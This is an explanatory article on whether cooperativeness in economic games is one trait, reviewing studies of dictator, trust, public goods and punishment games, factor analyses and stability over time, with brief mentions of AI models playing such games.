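# Is cooperativeness one trait? Evidence from economic games played by people and AI models

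## What would it mean for cooperation to be one trait?

Economic games are experiments in which people make choices about real money, and each person's earnings depend partly on what the others choose. Researchers use them to measure prosocial behaviour, which means giving something up to benefit someone else. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) calls them a gold standard for this, because players have to give up money to look generous. AI models now play the same games, in studies such as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

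There are many such games, and they may not all measure the same thing. Someone who gives a stranger 40 of their 100 points when nothing obliges them to may or may not also pay into a group fund, repay a person who trusted them, or spend money to punish a cheat. If the first choice predicts the others, cooperativeness may be a single trait, like height, and people can be ranked on it from low to high. If not, "cooperative" is a loose word for several different dispositions. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand named the supposed single trait the "cooperative phenotype" in 2014.

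### The games

The rules and amounts below come from *The NZAVS Economic Decisions Project* (Claessens, 2020), which documents an online study of 1,045 adults in New Zealand. They played for points worth 3.5 New Zealand cents each. Everyone made one decision in every role, with anonymous partners. The computer matched players and calculated their earnings only after they had finished all the games.

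- Dictator game: one player has 100 points and the other has none. The player with the points gives away as many as they like, and the other has no say.
- Ultimatum game: one player offers a split of 100 points. If the other refuses the offer, both get nothing. Players in the second role name the smallest offer they would accept.
- Trust game: both players start with 50 points. The first player keeps the 50 or sends all of it, and the experimenter triples what arrives. The second player then returns anything from 0 to 150.
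- Prisoner's dilemma: both players start with 100 points and decide at the same moment whether to transfer 30, which the experimenter doubles. If both transfer, each ends with 130. If neither does, each keeps 100. If only one does, that player ends with 70 and the other with 160.
- Public goods game: four players start with 100 points each and put as many as they like into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and splits it evenly, so a contributor gets back half a point for each point put in.
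- Second-party punishment game: this is the prisoner's dilemma above with a penalty phase added. Each player can remove up to 50 points from the other, at a price of 1 point for every 5 removed, and can set one penalty for a partner who transferred and another for a partner who did not.
- Third-party punishment game: three players start with 100 points. Player A may take from player B, which costs B 50 points and gains A only 30. Player C, who has lost nothing, may then remove up to 100 points from A at the same price of 1 for 5.

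A player who cared only about money, and expected the same of everyone else, would not give, send or return anything, or punish anyone. But the New Zealanders gave away 38 points on average as dictators. In the trust game, 70% sent their 50 points, and second players said they would return 77 of the 150. They put 49 of their 100 points into the group fund, and 85% transferred in the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that a penalty phase would follow.

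### Averages and individuals

Those figures show that people cooperate a lot. But whether cooperativeness is one trait depends on whether the same people cooperate everywhere, which the figures don't show.

Two games can have the same average level of cooperation even if different people cooperate in each. In a hypothetical town, half the people give generously as dictators and never pay into a group fund, while the other half do the reverse. Average cooperation is 50% in both games, but anyone who expected the generous dictators to pay into the fund, and the others not to, would be wrong every time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is also making a claim about averages when it describes language models as "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma.

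High averages can even make it harder to measure differences between people. In another game in the New Zealand study, a two-person project paid off only if both players put in 30 points, and 96% of people did. Because nearly everyone made the same choice, the game provides almost no information about how people differ.

Real data also show that a model can predict the distribution of a group's choices without reliably predicting each person's choices. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had 72 students play an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma with one player moving first, and a two-person public goods game. They were testing an economic model in which people dislike having less than others and, separately, dislike having more. They used the ultimatum and dictator choices to estimate the strength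 of both dislikes for each of the 61 students whose choices were consistent enough, then used these estimates to predict choices in the other two games. The model predicted the distribution of the group's choices fairly well but often failed to predict which student would make which choice. Earlier support for models of this kind had come largely from comparing different groups of people in different games, which cannot reveal this failure.

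### The simplest one-trait model

What would a genuine one-trait theory look like? The simplest version gives each person a single number, *a*, and says that they choose whatever makes this sum largest:

own payoff + *a* × the other player's payoff

*Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) calls a player altruistic if *a* is above zero, selfish if it is zero and spiteful if it is below zero. If there are several other players, *a* applies to each one's payoff. The important assumption is that each person has the same *a* in every game.

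Under this model, a person cooperates whenever the benefit to others, multiplied by *a*, exceeds the cost to themselves. In the group fund, a contributed point becomes two, and each of the four players receives half a point. The contributor loses half a point, and the other three gain one and a half points in total. So contributing is worthwhile if 1.5*a* is greater than 0.5, or *a* is greater than 1/3. The other thresholds follow in the same way.

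| Choice | Cost to the player | Change for the other player(s) | The player does it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute 1 point to the four-person fund | 0.5 | +1.5 | *a* > 1/3 |
| Transfer 30 points that become 60 | 30 | +60 | *a* > 1/2 |
| Give 1 point as dictator | 1 | +1 | *a* > 1 |
| Return 1 point in the trust game | 1 | +1 | *a* > 1 |
| Pay 1 point to remove 5 | 1 | −5 | *a* < −1/5 |
| Refuse an offer of 20 points out of 100 | 20 | −80 | *a* < −1/4 |

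The first three rows predict that everyone who gives as a dictator will also transfer in the prisoner's dilemma, and that everyone who transfers there will also contribute to the fund. A person's *a* determines how many of the three games they cooperate in.

A single trait can therefore produce different behaviour in different games. Somebody with an *a* of 0.4 consistently pays into the fund and keeps their money in the other two games. People do respond to payoffs in roughly this way. In experiments by the economist Martin Sefton and co-authors, most of those who moved second in eight different prisoner's dilemmas changed strategy between games. They repaid cooperation more often when defecting would have gained them less, and when it would have cost the first player more.

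Sending money in the trust game has no fixed place on the staircase, because it depends on how much the sender expects to get back. A sender who expects nothing back gives up 50 so that the other player gains 150, which requires an *a* above 1/3. A sender who expects the 77 points that people actually returned expects to gain 27, and would send the money even with an *a* of zero. Two people with the same concern for others can therefore act differently because one expects less back.

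In the New Zealand averages, dictator giving was the lowest of the three, as the staircase predicts. But the prisoner's dilemma came out above the fund (85% against 49%), when its higher threshold (1/2 against 1/3) should have put it below. The penalty phase may explain this. Players removed an average of 27 points from a partner who had not transferred and 9 from one who had, so a player who foresaw this would expect transferring to save 18 points. That reduces the net loss from transferring from 30 points to 12 and the threshold to about 1/5, which puts the games in the observed order. I would not put much weight on this match, because the averages would look the same if quite different people had cooperated in each game.

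### Where the simple model breaks down

Other parts of the same data fit the model less well. The model implies that people give all 100 points or none, because if one point is worth giving, so is every other. But many people gave something in between. If everyone had given either 0 or 100 points to the fund, an average of 49 would come with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of 50, but the actual figure was 32. For dictators it was 20, compared with the 49 that all-or-nothing giving would produce.

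Levine's version also keeps *a* below 1, on the assumption that nobody cares more about a stranger than about themselves. The assumption is sensible, but it implies that no dictator ever gives anything.

Punishment fits the simple model even less well. In that model, only a spiteful person pays to destroy someone else's points, and they should do it regardless of what the other person has done. Yet the New Zealanders removed three times as much from partners who had failed to transfer as from those who had transferred. They also said, on average, that they would refuse ultimatum offers below 36 points. Turning down 35 requires an *a* below about −0.54, while giving anything as a dictator requires an *a* above 1, so no single value can account for both.

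Levine ran into the ultimatum problem in a different form. He used the rate at which people refused offers to work out how many spiteful players there must be, and how spiteful. But the people making the offers come from the same population, and people that spiteful should have demanded a good deal more for themselves than they did. His solution was to let a player's regard for someone depend on what that someone seems to be like. The weight on the other player's payoff becomes

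(own *a* + λ × the other player's *a*) / (1 + λ)

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for everybody. If λ is 0, this is the simple model again. If λ is 1, the weight is the plain average of the two players' coefficients. A person whose own *a* is 0.3 then puts a weight of 0.6 on a partner they take to have an *a* of 0.9, and will transfer 30 points to them. Facing a partner they take to be at −0.9, the same person has a weight of −0.3 and will pay to punish.

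People in the richer model still differ in only one respect, their own *a*, so a one-trait theory can allow for punishment if it also includes how people react to one another. But Levine's evidence concerns populations rather than individuals. He shows that roughly the same spread of altruism and spite fits several experiments with different participants.

A single weight also cannot represent at least one familiar motive, fairness, in the sense of keeping the two payoffs close together. Thielmann and colleagues list six motives that may drive choices in games. Some are points on Levine's line: at *a* = 0 a player wants the most money for themselves, at *a* = 1 the largest total for the pair, and at *a* = −1 the largest lead over the other player. Fairness is not on the line, because a player who wants it helps a person who is behind and holds back one who is ahead.

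### From correlations to factors

Most research on this question measures the same people in several games and looks at the correlations, without assuming a formula like Levine's.

A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and says how closely two measures move together across people. Suppose dictator giving and fund contributions correlated at 0.4 in New Zealand (a figure chosen for illustration). Someone who gave 58 points as a dictator is one standard deviation above the average of 38. The best guess for their contribution is then 0.4 standard deviations above the average of 49, or about 62. That is a real improvement on guessing 49 for everyone. It's also a modest one, since the typical error of the guess falls only from 32 points to 29. The square of the correlation, here 0.16, is the proportion of the variance in one measure that the other can account for. (Variance is the standard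 deviation squared.)

A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from a set of correlations. The one-factor model says that each person has some level of the factor *F*, and that their score in each game, put on a common scale, is

score = loading × *F* + remainder

A game's loading measures how strongly it reflects the factor. The remainder covers everything else that affects choices in the game, such as features peculiar to it, misunderstandings or a passing mood. If the remainders are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two games is the product of their loadings. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* likens the resulting grid of correlations to a multiplication table. Four games that all correlate at 0.4 would each have a loading of 0.63, the square root of 0.4, and the factor would explain 40% of the variance in each. This model treats the choices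 as effects of a trait, which makes them a reflective measure, whereas in a formative measure the choices define the score.

Papers often report a different figure, the share of variance that the first component explains. It comes from the first eigenvalue of the correlation grid, which is the most variance that any one weighted sum of the measures can capture. For *k* measures that all correlate at *r*, the best weights are equal and the first eigenvalue is

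1 + (*k* − 1)*r*

If four measures all correlate with each other at 0.4, their first principal component has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. Each measure has a variance of 1, so the total is 4, and the component accounts for 55% of it.

That figure overstates how much the four measures have in common. Even four uncorrelated measures would give 25%. Only 1.6 of the 2.2 units come from the common factor, and 1.6 out of the total of 4 is the 40% given earlier. The other 0.6 is leftover variance from the individual games, which the weighted sum also includes.

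The 55% figure doesn't even show that there is a single factor. Suppose two measures of giving correlate at 0.8, two measures of punishment also correlate at 0.8, and every giving measure correlates at 0.2 with every punishment measure. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2, so the share is still 55%, but the data contain two clusters. The second eigenvalue is now 1.4, compared with 0.6 in the earlier example. The correlations also don't fit the multiplication table. With one factor, the product of the two correlations within the pairs should equal the product of two correlations between the pairs. Here the products are 0.64 and 0.04.

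### Three models of the same data

Researchers therefore compare rival structures by checking how well each reproduces the observed correlations. *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* (Dunn and McCray, 2020) explains the main candidates using language tests, where researchers similarly ask whether reading, listening, speaking and writing are one ability or four.

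In the one-factor model, a single factor underlies every measure. In the correlated-factors model, each group of measures has its own factor, and these factors may correlate, but there is no general factor. In the bifactor model, every measure loads on a general factor, and specific factors account for what some measures share beyond it.

The last two can describe the same numbers. In the example with two clusters, a correlated-factors model has a giving trait and a punishing trait that correlate at 0.25. A bifactor model has a general factor that explains 20% of the variance in each measure, and specific factors that explain another 60%. Somebody could call this "two traits, weakly related" or "one trait plus a good deal else", but the sizes of the parts are more informative than the label.

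McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, fitted all three structures to data from real games. Their 276 participants, mostly students in Miami, played six rounds as dictator and six each as sender and returner in a trust game. On average they gave away 36% of their money as dictators and sent 50% as senders. One measure of a model's fit is the typical gap between the correlations it implies and those in the data. The one-factor model had a gap of 0.17, which is poor. With three correlated factors, one for each role, the gap fell to 0.031, and the factors correlated with one another at 0.53 to 0.63. The bifactor model had a gap of 0.028 and matched the three-factor model on two other standard indices.

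So a single factor was not enough, even for three decisions that all involve handing money to a stranger, though the three were strongly related. Some of the one-factor model's poor fit is to be expected, since six rounds of one game will resemble each other more than they resemble the other decisions. The bifactor result also needs careful interpretation, because McAuliffe and colleagues used a variant in which one game gets no specific factor and so defines the general one. They chose returning money in the trust game, reasoning that reciprocity and fairness both favour repaying someone who took a risk. Another choice would have fitted equally well and given the "general" factor a somewhat different meaning. Dunn and McCray warn against using statistical fit alone to decide how many dimensions there are, and this example seems to me to show why.

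### What a yes would require

The first requirement is that every pair of behaviours the theory counts as cooperative be positively correlated. Researchers have to specify those behaviours before seeing the data, because otherwise they can make opposite results look like a success. For example, the simple weight model predicts that people who punish more will give less, whereas a theory in which cooperative people enforce the rules predicts that they will give more.

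Even if cooperativeness is one trait, the correlations between games need not be large. Suppose the staircase model is exactly true, 85% of people transfer in the prisoner's dilemma, and 20% give as dictators. Everyone who gives also transfers, so a single trait explains every choice. Yet the correlation between the two yes-or-no choices is only 0.21, because most people who transfer don't give. Careless answers would lower it further.

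If cooperativeness is one trait, a one-factor model should also fit, and fit better than models with more factors. If it doesn't, a bifactor model could still support a weaker version of the claim, provided its general factor accounts for much of what the games measure. The general factor would then be one trait among several, and we would need to know how much of the variance it explains.

Even a perfect fit would not show what the factor is. McAuliffe and colleagues point out that the games share an unusual setting, in which the money is a windfall, the partner is anonymous, and the players are unlikely to meet again. People might respond consistently to that setting and to nothing else. The correlations would then be method variance, meaning that they come from the shared format rather than a shared trait. One way to test this is to see whether behavior in the games predicts cooperation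 in a different setting. Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure that, but a person who wants to look good in front of a researcher may both share money and claim to be kind. The study therefore also collected ratings of the participants from 587 of their friends, relatives and partners. The general factor from the games correlated at 0.14 to 0.21 with people's descriptions of their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and at 0.17 to 0.33 with the ratings by people who knew them. These correlations are some evidence for a trait that extends beyond the games, but they are of little use for predicting what a particular person will do.

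Finally, a trait has to persist over time. Two hundred of the Miami participants came back at least a week later and played again. This time the general factor was significantly related to only one of the six ratings, trustworthiness as judged by others, at 0.24. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that the games measure something different once people have experience with them.

To test whether individuals are consistent over time, one has to correlate each person's choices in 2019 with the same person's choices in 2020, because group averages can stay the same while individuals change. When 636 of the New Zealanders played again in late 2020, more than a year after the first round, they put an average of 50 points into the fund, compared with 49 for the original group, and returned an average of 77 points in the trust game, the same as before. Those averages would be the same even if the most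 and least generous people had traded places.

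## Do people who cooperate in one game cooperate in others?

People who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others, though less reliably than the phrase "cooperative phenotype" suggests. *Humans display a "cooperative phenotype" that is domain general and temporally stable* (Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, 2014) claims that the same people cooperate across different games and still do so months later.

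### The 2014 study

The first experiment had 576 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. All of them lived in the United States. Each made eight decisions in one-shot games, where partners played together only once, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge later.

Four of the decisions were cooperative: giving as a dictator, sending money in the trust game, returning it, and contributing to a group fund. Three were about punishment: the smallest ultimatum offer a person would accept, and how much they would spend to punish in the second-party and third-party punishment games. The eighth was a bid in an all-pay auction, where everyone pays what they bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize.

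The four cooperative decisions correlated with one another at 0.407 on average, and the three punishment decisions at 0.231. Cooperative decisions were almost uncorrelated with punishment decisions, except for a correlation of 0.15 between repaying trust and second-party punishment. Auction bids belonged to neither group. So even in the study that named it, the cooperative phenotype included giving, trusting, repaying and contributing, but not punishment.

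In a second experiment, Peysakhovich and colleagues gave 497 people the chance to do some unpaid proofreading, and those who cooperated more in the games were more willing to help. Proofreading requires effort rather than money, so this is some evidence that the games measure more than a habit of splitting points.

### How large is a correlation of 0.4?

Take two people at random and see which of them is more generous in one game. How often will the same person be the more generous in another? If the games are unrelated, the answer is half the time. If scores in both games follow a bell curve and there are no ties, the answer is

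1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For a correlation of 0.4 this comes to 63%, or about five pairs in eight. At 0.2 it is 56%.

Those figures are for random pairs of people, many of whom cooperate about equally in the first game. Prediction is easier when the two people differ more in that game. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other is a standard deviation below, and the correlation between the games is 0.4, the more cooperative person in the first game will also cooperate more in the second 73% of the time.

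Observing people in more than one game also improves predictions. Suppose every pair of four decisions correlates at 0.407. A person's average over three of them then correlates at 0.52 with the fourth, and whichever of two people is more generous on that average is also more generous in the fourth decision about 67% of the time. A factor can be real and still predict any single choice poorly, because much of each choice has nothing to do with the factor. Averaging removes some of that unrelated variation.

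### The claim that two factors explain 79%

Peysakhovich and colleagues also report that two factors, one for cooperation and one for punishment, explain over 79% of the variance. If that means all the variance in the eight decisions, it is hard to reconcile with correlations of only 0.4 and 0.2.

The eigenvalue formula from earlier, 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, gives a rough check. Four decisions that correlate at 0.407 have a first eigenvalue of 2.22, and three that correlate at 0.231 have one of 1.46. These add up to 3.68 out of a total of 8, or 46%. If some correlations within a group are much higher than others, the share rises a little but stays far below 79%. Some of that 46% is variance specific to individual games. On these averages, the variance shared by the decisions within each group is about 29% of the total.

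The 79% is most likely a share of the common variance, meaning the variance that the decisions share with one another, which is how some statistical software reports factor results. Such a figure measures how well two factors summarise whatever the games have in common, and it would be high even if they had very little in common. This explanation is inferred from the published averages, not stated in the paper, but no set of correlations with those averages would produce 79% of the total variance.

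The difference matters when people compare studies. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* (Rostovtseva, Puurtinen and colleagues, 2023) shows the 79% in the same figure as its own result of 40.6%. Because the 40.6% is a share of the total variance, it is fairer to compare it with something like 46%. A reader who compared it with the 79% could easily conclude that the pattern was only about half as strong.

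### Replications in New Zealand and elsewhere

The closest replication comes from the New Zealand games described earlier. In *Cooperative phenotype predicts economic conservatism, policy views, and political party support*, Claessens, Sibley and colleagues registered their prediction of two factors in advance, then analysed 926 of the players. The analysis used the same six games as the 2014 study, leaving out the auction.

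The decisions again fell into two groups, cooperation and punishment. Most of the cooperative decisions correlated positively with one another (0.07 to 0.33), as did all of the punishment decisions (0.10 to 0.49). A model with one factor for each group fitted well, and the correlations it implied typically differed from the real ones by 0.04. The two factors correlated at −0.20, so more cooperative players were, if anything, slightly less inclined to punish.

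But the correlations were clearly weaker than in the 2014 American study. The highest correlation reported among the New Zealanders' cooperative decisions was 0.33, which is below the average in the American data. Two components explained 44% of the variance in the New Zealanders' seven decisions. Based on the reported averages, two components would explain about 53% for the same decisions in the 2014 study, and they would explain 29% if the decisions were completely unrelated. The New Zealand result is therefore a little under two-thirds of the way from no structure to the structure found in 2014.

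Rostovtseva and colleagues had 176 people make decisions in ten situations, for stakes more than 20 times those of the 2014 study, and replaced the abstract rules with short stories. The trust game was about leaving goods with an unknown market seller. The prisoner's dilemma was about two cyclists ahead of the pack, each deciding whether to take a turn in the wind or shelter behind the other. In another story, two students had to write a joint report, and each chose how much of the work to do.

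Seven of the decisions formed a cluster: giving, making fair ultimatum offers, trusting, repaying trust, sharing work, not free-riding in the prisoner's dilemma, and coordinating with a friend on where to meet. Punishing and demanding a high ultimatum offer were not part of it. Six of the nine decisions in the analysis loaded on the first component, which explained 25.2% of the variance in all nine. Six decisions would produce a component of that size if each pair correlated at about 0.25.

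The best evidence for the cluster is probably that it appeared despite such different stories and stakes. The second component is less stable, since it changed considerably when Rostovtseva and colleagues added the tenth decision, the ultimatum offer.

The stag hunt gave different results in the two studies. In this game, cooperating pays best if everyone does it, but a player risks being the only one who does. The New Zealand version, a four-person project that failed unless all four contributed, loaded on the cooperation factor. In the version that Rostovtseva and colleagues used, two peach sellers could both hold out for a high price, or either could undercut the other. Cooperation in that version correlated only with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps this is because keeping prices high together is an unusual form of kindness, or because the decision depends mostly on what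 a person expects the other seller to do.

### More than 7,000 people in four countries

*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) has the largest sample, combining data on more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. It concludes that the cooperative phenotype generalizes across countries.

Most of the people in the headline number, however, were Norwegians who played only the dictator game, so their data can't show whether they behave consistently across games. Only 605 of the Norwegians also played a public goods game. Together with the 1,101 people from the other data set, this means the correlation between dictator game giving and public goods contributions is based on about 1,700 people.

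That correlation was 0.22 in Norway, 0.31 in the United States, 0.13 in Austria and 0.12 in Sweden. The Swedish sample had 199 people, so the true correlation there could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.25. The difference between the American and Austrian correlations is larger than chance would easily produce. It may not be due to nationality, because the Americans were adults answering a web survey, while the Austrians and Swedes were students in a laboratory.

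The Norwegian prisoner's dilemma correlated more weakly with the other games, at 0.13 with contributions to the fund and 0.05 with dictator giving. The second correlation was not statistically significant even with 915 people. The design would lower both correlations, because a yes-or-no choice carries less information than an amount and people played the prisoner's dilemma about four months after the other two games. The delay matters less than one might expect, for reasons explained below.

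### The same payoffs in a different format

In all of these comparisons, the two games differ in many ways at once, so a low correlation could mean either that people are inconsistent or that they are responding to different incentives. In *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas*, Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2020) ruled out different incentives as an explanation by giving 114 people the same payoffs in two formats.

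In one format, each member of a group of four had 20 points and could put any number of them into a fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.4 and shared out equally. Participants said what they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. If the other three put in everything, a person who did the same ended up with 28 points, and one who put in 5 ended up with 37.75. In the other format, people faced three others who had already cooperated, and chose between two options that paid those same amounts. Mullett and colleagues repeated this with two other sets of payoffs, one in which contributions became more valuable as the fund grew and one in which they became less valuable.

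The study first sorted people into types by how they contributed to a shared fund. About 69% were conditional cooperators, whose contributions roughly tracked those of others. Another 11% maximised their own earnings, and 20% mostly contributed nothing. These types only loosely predicted behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma, where the only options were to cooperate or defect. When a single partner had already cooperated, 92% of the earnings-maximisers and 70% of the non-contributors defected. But 44% of the conditional cooperators also defected, although anyone who consistently matched what others did would have cooperated.

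Across all the versions, 28% of responses were clear reversals, in which someone chose generously in one format and selfishly in the other for the same money. These reversals are weaker evidence against a stable trait than they first appear, because in the four-person version described above they went mostly in one direction. In that version, 60 people said they would put all 20 points into the fund if the others did, and 24 said they would put in 5 or fewer. About 32 of the 60 took the selfish option in the two-option format, while only about 3 of the 24 took the generous one.

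So most of the reversals were toward less generosity. The two-option format seems to have made people less generous in general, which can happen without much changing who is more generous than whom. High contributors were still more likely to choose the generous option: 47% did, compared with 13% of low contributors. If both measures are treated as yes-or-no variables, the correlation between them is about 0.32, although leaving out the people in the middle inflates it.

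Finer measures also predicted choices better than types did. When Mullett and colleagues described each person's contributions with a curve instead of a label, the curve significantly predicted that person's two-option choices, about equally well whether or not the two formats had the same payoffs. Mullett and colleagues take this as a sign of a general trait, but with 114 people the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage for matching payoffs. Still, the study makes a good case against dividing people into "cooperators" and "defectors" based on one game, because much of the consistency seems to be in differences of degree that those labels omit.

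### A small study that seems to disagree

Critics of the single-trait view can cite Blanco and colleagues, who found that an inequality model predicted group behaviour better than individual behaviour. Their 61 students each made six decisions. Only five of the 15 correlations between those decisions were significant at the 1% level, and the other ten were not significant at the 5% level.

Four of the five involved whether people cooperated as the second player in a prisoner's dilemma after the first player had cooperated. This correlated at 0.49 with ultimatum offers, 0.43 with cooperating as first player, 0.41 with contributions to the fund and 0.34 with generosity in the modified dictator game. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the first and second moves are linked because people who would repay cooperation expect others to do the same, so cooperating first seems safer to them.

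How much the lack of significant results elsewhere counts against a common trait depends on the true correlation between games. With 61 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.4 between two games about 90% of the time, but a correlation of 0.2 only about a third of the time. The small sample is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of significant results if the 2014 figure is right for games in general, but it could well explain it if the later, lower figures are right.

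The sizes of the correlations are more informative than the number that are significant. The ten correlations among the five cooperative decisions are all positive and average 0.25, about the same as the other studies found after 2014. These exclude the smallest ultimatum offer a student would accept, which other studies group with punishment. Of the 61 students, 20 were either cooperative in all four of the choices that Blanco and colleagues compared or uncooperative in all four. If the choices were unrelated and each was fifty-fifty, only about eight students would be this consistent.

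The last column of the table uses the formula given above, so it is approximate for games in which many people make identical choices.

| Study | People | Cooperative decisions compared | Correlation | Same person more generous in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich and colleagues | 576 | Four decisions in three games | 0.41 (average) | 63% |
| Reigstad and colleagues, United States | 582 | Dictator game and public goods game | 0.31 | 60% |
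| Blanco and colleagues | 61 | Five decisions in four games | 0.25 (average) | 58% |
| Reigstad and colleagues, Norway | 605 | Dictator game and public goods game | 0.22 | 57% |
| Reigstad and colleagues, Austria | 320 | Dictator game and public goods game | 0.13 | 54% |
| Reigstad and colleagues, Sweden | 199 | Dictator game and public goods game | 0.12 | 54% |
| Claessens and colleagues | 926 | Several games | 0.07 to 0.33 | 52% to 61% |

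The 2014 average is at the top of this range. A typical correlation between two cooperative decisions is probably closer to 0.2 or 0.25. At that level, knowing which of two people was more generous in one game raises the chance of correctly guessing who was more generous in another from 50% to about 57%. McAuliffe and colleagues' concern about the unusual setting that the games share applies to every row, so a positive correlation doesn't establish where the consistency comes from.

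### When selfish people cooperate too

Nearly all of this evidence comes from games in which cooperating costs money and brings no guaranteed return. Most everyday cooperation is between people who will meet again, so cooperating can benefit them later. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) examined whether generous people also cooperate more when they interact repeatedly.

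The 278 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 7/8 chance after each round of playing another with the same partner. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group. One move in eight was reversed, so a defection might be an accident. Afterwards, each participant played a dictator game, deciding how to split $6 with someone from a later experiment.

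When the benefit was 3 units, players who cared only about money could not sustain cooperation, because the gains from future cooperation were too small to outweigh the temptation to defect. In that group, generous dictators cooperated more than selfish ones. In the other three groups, where cooperation could pay in the long run, dictator giving did not predict how often people cooperated. There was weak evidence that selfish dictators were less likely than generous ones to defect all the time.

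This makes sense if selfish people with some foresight cooperate whenever it benefits them. The cooperative phenotype, if it exists, is then a disposition to cooperate at a personal loss, and it should be visible only in games where cooperating means a loss. Measuring cooperativeness by a person's choices in a long-running partnership would capture patience and strategy as much as kindness.

### Recent large studies

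*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (2025), by Andre, Boneva and colleagues, is the biggest recent study of cooperation, with 50,339 people in 125 countries. In the American version, people were paired, and each chose between $100 and $70. If both chose $70, a charity that fights global warming received $400. Worldwide, 69% of people chose the smaller amount.

Each person made only one such decision, so the study can show whether the same countries cooperate in different games, but not whether the same people do. Countries that cooperated more in this game also tended to cooperate more in an earlier set of prisoner's dilemmas across 42 countries, with a correlation of about 0.29. However, they did not tend to score higher on an index that other researchers had compiled from decades of separate experiments. Even if the correlation between countries were high, the correlation between individuals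 within each country could be zero.

Children show a pattern that partly resembles the adult one. *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 19 decisions in five games, which produced three factors. The first combined contributions to a group fund, dictator giving, honesty in a deception game, and willingness to accept low ultimatum offers. Group contributions and dictator giving are also at the core of the adult factor. Willingness to accept low offers fits the small negative correlation in New Zealand, where more cooperative adults were slightly less inclined to punish.

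### Are people consistent over time?

The third experiment in the 2014 study brought 345 people back after an average of 124 days. The correlation between their cooperation on the two occasions was 0.36 according to the text, but 0.41 according to a figure caption. With either number, in roughly 62% of pairs of people, the person who cooperated more the first time would also cooperate more the second time.

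Reigstad and colleagues found something similar in Norway over about four months. They sorted people by their first choices in the dictator and public goods games, then looked at their choices in a later dictator game and prisoner's dilemma. People who had given nothing in either of the first games later cooperated at a rate of about 30%, compared with about 50% for those who had given something but not everything and about 60% for those who had given everything. In the American data from 2014, the rate for people who had given nothing was 21%.

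They also gave each person a stability score, which is 1 minus the difference between their average cooperation on the two occasions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Norwegian and American data combined, 71% of people scored above 0.67, which Reigstad and colleagues call a high degree of stability. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 would score that high about 55% of the time, and more often if most of them were near the middle.

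The Norwegian correlations are better evidence. Contributions to the group fund correlated at 0.22 with dictator giving in the same survey, and at 0.24 with giving in a dictator game four months later. The two dictator games correlated with each other at only 0.25. The second had fewer options and a chance of punishment for stingy players, so it wasn't an exact repeat. But if a public goods game predicts dictator giving about as well as another dictator game does, much of the apparent inconsistency between games may come from the unreliability of single choices.

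Single choices can be much steadier than that over a short period. Rostovtseva and colleagues had people make each decision three times, once with an anonymous partner and twice with a partner they had seen in a silent video. The agreement among a person's three amounts, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for dictator giving and 0.52 for repaying trust. Some of this agreement must come from people remembering what they did a few minutes earlier.

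The New Zealand follow-up is the longest of the studies with a full set of cooperation games. In *Cooperative phenotype predicts political ideology eighteen months later*, Claessens, Sibley and colleagues analysed 631 people who had played in both 2019 and 2020. They estimated a cooperation factor from the dictator, trust and public goods games in each year, and the 2019 factor predicted the 2020 factor with a standardised coefficient of 0.65.

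Claessens and colleagues also showed that the four decisions were related to the factor in the same way both times. This is a precondition for testing whether the trait is stable, although they treat it as evidence of stability. Both this result and the unchanged averages could occur even if people's rankings on the factor had changed completely, and only the coefficient of 0.65 rules that out.

The New Zealand stability of 0.65 is much higher than the 0.36 from 2014, even though more than four times as long passed between measurements. Most of the difference may come from the method. The 2014 figure is a correlation between people's actual choices, which are noisy, while the New Zealand figure comes from a factor model, which tries to estimate what the correlation would be without the noise. Suppose the four decisions in New Zealand correlated at 0.2 on average, roughly the middle of the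 reported range. Then only half of the variance in a person's average over the four would come from the factor, and a stability of 0.65 in the factor would appear as a correlation of about 0.33 between the two averages. That is close to 0.36, so the two studies could easily be describing the same degree of consistency.

Claessens and colleagues cite studies suggesting that behavior in single games is somewhat stable over even longer periods, with positive correlations after one year and after six. In their own follow-up, 40% of the original players did not take part. If people who stay in a long-running survey are also steadier in other ways, the figure for everyone would be lower than 0.65.

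## Is punishing cheats part of being cooperative?

In both the 2014 American study and its New Zealand replication, punishing cheats formed a separate cluster from giving, trusting, repaying and contributing. This is surprising, because punishing a cheat costs the punisher money and may lead the cheat to treat others better later. Either punishment is not part of cooperativeness, or those games measure it poorly.

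### Strong reciprocity

The economists Ernst Fehr, Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter are among the main proponents of a theory that cooperating and punishing cheats are parts of one disposition, which they call strong reciprocity. People with this disposition are willing to cooperate with those who behave fairly and to punish those who don't, even when neither will bring any benefit later. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* (2015) describes its two forms. A strong positive reciprocator gives up resources to reward someone who cooperates, while a strong negative reciprocator gives them up to punish a free rider, someone who enjoys what others contribute without contributing.

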